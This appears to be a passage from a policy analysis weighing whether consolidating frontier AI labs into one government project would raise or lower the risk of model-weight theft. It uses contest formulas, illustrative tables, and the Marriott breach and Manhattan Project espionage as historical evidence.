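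Marriott had kept the two companies' networks apart, so the intruder never got into Marriott's own. Marriott still became responsible for a theft that had started two years before it owned the other company. A merged AI project would be in a worse position if it connected the labs' networks to pool their work. Suppose that each of three labs has an independent 30 per cent chance of harbouring an undetected intruder, an illustrative figure that Harris and Harris would call far too low. The chance that at least one does is 65.7 per cent (1 − 0.7³), and after the networks join, that intruder may be able to reach the secrets of all three.

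### Moving weights, staff and access systems

The weights are the easiest part of a merger to handle safely because the project doesn't have to move them. It could leave each lab's existing models where they are, under their current security, and train its next model at a new site. The old models would become outdated within months. If the project did move them, each transfer would create another copy, and somebody would have to confirm that the old copies and their backups were gone. Verifying that a file has been deleted from five companies' servers is harder than checking that a vault is empty, as Livermore's inspectors could, particularly if a cloud host made copies automatically.

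The quick way to merge two companies is to make their login systems trust each other, so that everyone can work together immediately. An intruder with one stolen login at the weakest lab might then be able to use it everywhere, and Starwood's attacker got as far as he did by collecting logins. A safer project would issue everyone new accounts and machines, treat all the old networks as hostile, and review code before bringing it across. This could take many months, and researchers would be cut off from their own tools for part of it.

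Staff are probably the hardest part, and the hospital results suggest that the danger starts before anyone has moved. Some researchers would learn that their team duplicates another one, and others would object to working for the government. Foreign recruiters would know which people to approach and roughly when their access would end. Security staff who expect to be disbanded also have reason to leave early. Livermore planned for this by offering its security staff retention bonuses and a 12-month transition to other jobs. A Department of Energy review put the bonuses at about $15.2 million over three years, or roughly six months of the expected savings. An AI merger could well copy that arrangement, but it would be far more expensive because of what frontier labs pay good security engineers.

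Clement's doubling gives a rough idea of how many thefts a badly managed transition would add. In the earlier example, three labs that each have a 20 per cent yearly chance of a theft suffer 0.6 thefts a year between them on average. If merging them takes two years and doubles that rate during the merger, it adds 1.2 thefts. The table shows how long the merged project would then need to make up for them.

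| Merged project's yearly chance of a theft | Thefts avoided per year | Years needed after a two-year merger | Years needed after a six-month merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the same as one lab) | 0.4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 40.6% (from the count of entry points) | 0.19 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

The calculation treats all thefts as equally harmful and borrows its multiplier from hospitals, so it can show the general pattern of risk but not its size. It does suggest that speed matters a lot. A merger that takes two years and makes up for its added risk three years later is of little use to someone who expects the decisive models to arrive within three years. But the Pentagon's stacks went wrong because they were rushed, and a six-month merger that skipped the inspections might much more than double the risk.

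If models are going to become much more dangerous, a government that wants to merge the labs should do it early, while a theft would do less harm. Waiting for an emergency would mean that the most vulnerable period, the merger itself, comes when a theft would do the most harm.

### What the Manhattan Project lost

The US-China Commission chose the Manhattan Project as the precedent for its recommendation. It was a single project in the sense used here, with one organisation and several sites, and Y-12 began as one of those sites. According to AI Frontiers, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. Scientists at Los Alamos lived on the site, worked in separate groups and could not discuss their work at dinner.

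Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project even though compartmentation kept the whole bomb design from almost everyone. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist on the project, was one of the few who knew the whole design, and he passed on detailed information about Los Alamos. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that only about 150 people in the country would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Alan Nunn May also gave secrets to the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists once suggested that perhaps ten more Western scientists had done so without being identified, though that is a guess.

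As evidence about P, this is one breach of one project by a very determined state. Secrecy on a scale no AI company has attempted did not keep that state out. We can't tell from this case whether several smaller bomb projects would have leaked more, because nobody ran them.

The evidence on C is better. Dean estimated that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, told an interviewer that spies like Fuchs had saved "maybe one or two years at most" (Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017)). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Dean had some reason to exaggerate the damage and Flerov to play it down, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. A reviewer in the CIA's journal goes further and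 calls the first Soviet test the direct result of espionage.

Russians also argued about how much espionage had helped the Soviet atomic bomb project. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind its success. Furious scientists published the secret record to show what they had done themselves, though they admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends. An AI lab's experimental records could help a thief in the same way.

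The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, about 49 months later. If espionage saved the Soviet Union between six and 24 months, the lead would otherwise have been 55 to 73 months, so the theft cut it by between a ninth and a third. In the earlier estimate, stealing a merged project's weights eliminated the whole lead on the first day. The Soviet theft saved less because it provided instructions, and the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors, produce the plutonium and make the conventional explosives. A thief with algorithmic secrets is in a similar position, but a thief with finished weights has the equivalent of the bomb itself. The Manhattan Project is therefore a reasonable guide to the theft of methods, but it would understate the loss from stolen weights. The Soviet gain also lasted, because a bomb design stays useful for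 longer than six months.

Soviet leaders were slow to use the intelligence they had. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let them do the work independently. Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency even as its first test approached, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. After Hiroshima, Stalin immediately authorised a crash programme and let Kurchatov have whatever he asked for. From then on, Kurchatov's strategy was to follow the Manhattan Project's route, according to The New York Review of Books.

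The Manhattan Project bears on Hadshar's argument that a merger would make China try harder. Stalin began competing at full speed only after the United States showed that the bomb worked, although Soviet spies had already reported on the huge project in detail. One case from the 1940s is weak evidence about China, and Stalin's government was unusually suspicious of its own informants. But it suggests that a rival's estimate of AI's value may depend more on what AI models visibly do than on how the US government organises the people who build them.

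## Combining the estimates in a worked calculation

This example multiplies the chance of a breach, from the contest formulas, by the harm, measured in months of lead lost. It assumes three labs that each spend 25 units on defence, and a prize of 100 for a thief who robs any of them. One unit of loss is 4.9 months of lead, the amount lost in a theft from the runner-up. A theft from a merged project with the same lead would mean losing 6.5 months, or 1.33 units. If merging stretched the lead to 12 months, the loss would be 2.45 units. The thief's prize rises in the same proportion, to 133 or 245. Each result covers one year. The defence budgets and the prize of 100 are invented, so the comparisons between cases matter more than the absolute numbers.

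### One project against three labs

If the lead stays the same, the merged project's chance of a theft is 1 − √(75/132.7) = 24.8 per cent, and its expected loss is 0.248 × 1.33 = 0.33. The table applies the same steps to the other arrangements, using unrounded ratios. The last column shows the lead the country would keep on average, given the chance of a theft.

| Arrangement | Defence | Prize | Chance of a breach | Loss in a breach | Expected loss | Average lead left |
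|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs as now | 25 each | 100 | 64.6% | 1 | 0.65 | 3.3 months |
| Merged, 6.5-month lead | 75 | 133 | 24.8% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 4.9 months |
| Merged, 12-month lead | 75 | 245 | 44.7% | 2.45 | 1.09 | 6.6 months |
| Three labs under a mandate | 50 each | 100 | 40.5% | 1 | 0.41 | 4.5 months |
| Merged, 6.5-month lead | 150 | 133 | 0% | 1.33 | 0 | 6.5 months |
| Merged, 12-month lead | 150 | 245 | 21.7% | 2.45 | 0.53 | 9.4 months |

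A merger that leaves the lead unchanged halves the expected loss. A merger that extends the lead to 12 months also makes a breach less likely, but it raises the expected loss from 0.65 to 1.09 because each theft does much more harm. Merging breaks even when the prize and the loss are about 1.8 times those of a single lab, which corresponds to a lead of 8.9 months.

Even a merger of two equal labs would pass that point. By the earlier rule that doubling the chips adds 3.25 months, a lead of 8.9 months takes only about two-thirds more chips than the leading lab has now, and the merger would double them. So in this example, the pooling that makes a merger attractive to people who want to win a race is also enough to make it the worse choice on expected loss.

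The last three rows double everyone's defence budget, with much the same result. The merged project with the unchanged lead now spends more on defence than the prize is worth, so the attacker stays away. With the longer lead, its expected loss is 0.53, against 0.41 for the mandated labs. The break-even rises to 2.2 times, or a lead of 11 months, so with stronger defences the merger can lengthen the lead further before it becomes the worse option. Merging more labs also raises the break-even, because there are more budgets to pool. With five labs at 25 units each, it is about 2.4.

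The mandate has to cover every lab to work well. If only the leading lab raised its defence from 25 to 75, the attacker would leave it alone and divide his effort between the other two, and the chance of at least one theft would fall only from 64.6 to 60.3 per cent. The extra defence would at least protect the best model. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) finds that defence works well against a calculating attacker when a few assets hold most of the value. When many assets are worth about the same, he moves to the next one. Frontier labs with similar models are closer to the second case.

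### Months lost and months left

The merged project with the 12-month lead has the highest expected loss of the first three rows, at 5.4 months. It also has the longest average lead left, at 6.6 months, because it started with 5.5 months more than the labs had.

Someone who cares only about staying ahead of China could accept every number in the table and still prefer the merger. Someone who worries about what a thief would do with the model should give more weight to the loss column, because the merged project's model would be more capable. The average also doesn't show how uneven the outcomes are, since the merged project keeps its full 12-month lead a little more than half the time and has no lead the rest of the time.

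A cautious planner's decision also depends on the choice of measure. When the defender can't know the attacker's probabilities, Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities the defender can't rule out. Applied to the uncertainty about the lead, their rule favours separate labs at both levels of spending, because the labs' losses of 0.65 and 0.41 are lower than the merged project's worst results of 1.09 and 0.53. If the measure is the lead left, the same rule favours the merger at both levels.

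The rest of the calculation uses expected loss because the dispute is about security. But a fair estimate has to include both the benefit and the liability of the 12-month lead.

### Which assumption changes the answer first

The case for merging is strongest when the lead stays at 6.5 months, so we can ask how far each assumption would have to change before that merger was no longer safer than three labs with 25 units each.

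| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the merger stops being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the merged project | 6.5 months | 8.9 months |
| Share of the pooled defence wasted | None | 54% |
| Value of the prize to the attacker, with the harm unchanged | 133 | 285 |
| Yearly chance that sabotage closes a one-site project, or the leading lab, for six months | None | 35% |
| Yearly chance of a breach through a supplier that everyone shares | None | No value does |
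| Limit on the attacker's budget | None | No value does |

The result is most sensitive to the assumed lead, and reverses if the lead increases by about 37 per cent. The other assumptions would have to change more, or in ways that seem less likely, to reverse it. Smaller changes can also reverse it together. If the merger stretched the lead only to eight months, wasting just over a fifth of the pooled defence would make the merger the worse choice.

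The Pentagon's security stacks show that pooled defences can disappoint, and *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some waste. In its model, an attacker uses AI both to strengthen attacks and to wear down defences. The more defences there are, the more the attacker gains from wearing them down, so 75 units in one place may protect less well than the contest formula assumes. Bono does not estimate the size of this effect for any real organisation. Growth could also weaken protection. If the project doubled its staff and systems on the same budget, each entry point would get half the protection. Effective defence would fall to 37.5 units and the expected loss would be 0.62, barely better than the labs' 0.65.

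Bono's main result favours whoever can combine warnings from many systems. He measures how much a unit of the attacker's spending achieves compared with a unit of the defender's. When a fixed capacity for processing warnings covers three systems, that ratio is three times as high as it is for one system. If each system's warnings are half as useful to the others as to itself, the ratio is only 1.5 times as high, and if they are fully useful, the number of systems makes no difference. A merged project could presumably combine its warnings more easily than three competitors, but labs under a mandate could share theirs too, which would bring their loss below 0.41. Bono expects companies to share too little without an outside push, because each uses its own resources to contribute while everyone benefits. He derived the result for one organisation with many systems, and he argues that it extends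 to several organisations but does not prove it.

Suppose a shared supplier gives the attacker a 10 per cent chance of reaching every lab, or the merged project, whatever they spend on defence. If he gets in this way, he takes the best model in either case. The labs' expected loss rises to 0.71 and the merged project's to 0.43, and the gap between them shrinks by a tenth. A higher chance would shrink the gap further without reversing it, so a common cause weakens the case for merging but can't by itself make a case against it.

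An attacker who has a small fixed budget and spends all of it is nearly three times as likely to steal from at least one of the three labs as from the merged project. The merger is then safer unless a theft from it does about three times as much harm as a theft from one lab. Even with the 12-month lead, the merger is safer as long as the attacker can't spend more than about 18 units. At the earlier figure of $10 million a unit, that is roughly $180 million, between RAND's ceilings for standard and top-priority state operations. A merger that lengthens the lead could therefore be better than separate labs against a state running standard operations, but worse against one that makes AI its top priority.

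A different model leads to the same conclusion about limited budgets. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews research on the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide fixed budgets among several contests and whoever spends more on a contest wins it. When the attacker needs to win only one contest, the defender has to increase its budget in proportion to the number of contests to stay equally secure. The contest formula gives a similar result: against an attacker with 20 units, three labs would need about 244 units in total to be as safe as a merged project with 75, or slightly more than three times as much.

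The table describes a merger that has already finished. Suppose that during the merger, the three labs' networks have been joined but each lab's old security team is working at half strength. The attacker then faces three targets with 12.5 units of defence each, and breaching any one of them leads to the best model. He has an 83 per cent chance of success, and the expected loss is 1.10 a year. That is 0.45 a year more than for the separate labs, whereas the finished project would lose 0.32 a year less than they would. A two-year merger would therefore need another 2.9 years after completion to make up for the extra expected losses. If the decisive period is expected to end three years after the merger begins, the merger has to finish within about 15 months to break even.

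Keeping the old networks apart until a new site is ready would stop a thief who got into one lab from reaching the others. The expected loss during the merger would then be 0.79 a year, and the consolidated project would make up for the extra losses of a two-year merger in less than a year. These figures assume that defences fall by half. Hospital breaches roughly doubled around mergers, which suggests the danger is real but is weak evidence of its size at an AI lab.

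If sabotage closed a one-site project for six months, the project would lose six months of lead, or 1.22 units. The same closure at the leading lab's only site would set the country back 1.6 months, or 0.33 units. If a closure is equally likely in both cases, the merger keeps its advantage until the chance reaches 35 per cent a year. If merging provokes sabotage that the separate labs would not have faced, that threshold falls to 26 per cent. Losing one of five equal sites would set a merged project back only 1.2 months, so sabotage of this kind would not reverse its advantage.

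### What the calculation cannot show

The model can't establish how likely a theft is, because the chance of a breach depends largely on the ratio of defence to prize, set here at 25 to 100, and nobody has measured either number. The public record doesn't help much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, whereas Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing them. His remark comes from a podcast about Congress and offers no new evidence. The model would give very different chances of a breach depending on which view it was tuned to fit.

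The value of the prize is also uncertain because a thief may not be able to use everything he steals. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. If a chip shortage halved both the value of a theft to China and the harm it did, the effect on the comparison would be the same as doubling every defence budget, and the break-even would again be 2.2 times instead of 1.8. But chip shortages can be temporary, and Transformer also reports the White House science adviser's view that a leading Chinese model was trained on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented in Thailand.

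The formula is another guess. Paarporn and Marden list several other rules for deciding who wins a contest, including a family in which the odds can change faster or slower with spending. One of these squares both sides' spending, so the chance of success is *a²/(a² + d²)* and outspending an opponent counts for more. Under this rule, the attacker concentrates on one lab and succeeds 72 per cent of the time, and he leaves the merged project alone while its lead stays at 6.5 months. The break-even falls from 1.8 to 1.5 times a single lab's prize, which means a lead of about 7.4 months. Above that point the attack becomes worthwhile, and the merged project's expected loss jumps from zero to 0.75. Near the break-even, a small error in estimating the prize could make a merged project look safe when it was worse than the labs.

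A smaller problem is that the example assumes a thief who attacks the separate labs always ends up with the runner-up's model. If he attacks all three labs equally, he sometimes gets the leader's and sometimes only the third lab's. Counting the best model he obtains raises the labs' expected loss from 0.65 to 0.69 and the break-even from 1.8 to 1.9. The correction matters more when attacks are cheap. If they cost a tenth as much, the attacker would usually steal the leader's model too, and the labs' expected loss is 1.10, slightly worse than the merged project's 1.01 with an unchanged lead. The simple version puts the labs' loss at only 0.94, which makes merging look worse.

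### Mistakes to look for in other estimates

Supporters of merging often count the reduction in targets but overlook the increase in the prize, meaning the value of what an attacker could steal. If three targets become one and the prize stays at 100, the merged project has a 13.4 per cent chance of a breach and an expected loss of 0.13. With the 12-month lead that supporters hope for, the expected loss is 1.09, about eight times as much. An estimate that assumes the merger produces a better model should also assume that the model is more attractive to steal.

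A subtler mistake is to raise the harm but keep the attacker's effort the same. Multiplying the 24.8 per cent chance from the table's second row by a loss of 2.45 gives 0.61, which makes the merger with a 12-month lead appear slightly safer than the labs. But the bigger prize leads the attacker to try harder, which raises the chance to 44.7 per cent and makes the merger clearly worse. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised a formula that had the same weakness and that American agencies were using to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Brown and Cox later noted that the formula ignores links between its factors. Here, the bigger prize raises both the chance and the harm.

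Brown and Cox also show how an attacker's research can make a careful estimate wrong. In their example, a terrorist chooses between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with 60 per cent. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. An analyst using the standard method would expect plan B and defend only against it, which saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, he switches to A four times in ten, and protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 on average. An estimate that assumes China will attack the leading lab, because that is the best target today, can go wrong in the same way.

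Critics of merging make the opposite mistake when they assume that the project would be a more valuable target but have only one lab's defences. A project with a 12-month lead and 25 units of defence has an expected loss of 1.67, but a government that merged three labs could spend all three of their budgets on defence unless it kept the money as savings.

The most common mistake is probably to compare a well-run merger with badly run labs. A merged project with 150 units of defence and a 12-month lead has an expected loss of 0.53, lower than the 0.65 for the labs as they are. Spending the same money on the separate labs would cut their loss to 0.41. Much of the apparent benefit of merging in such an estimate therefore comes from doubling security spending. Comparing labs under a perfectly enforced mandate with a merged project that wastes half its budget can bias the estimate towards separate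 labs.
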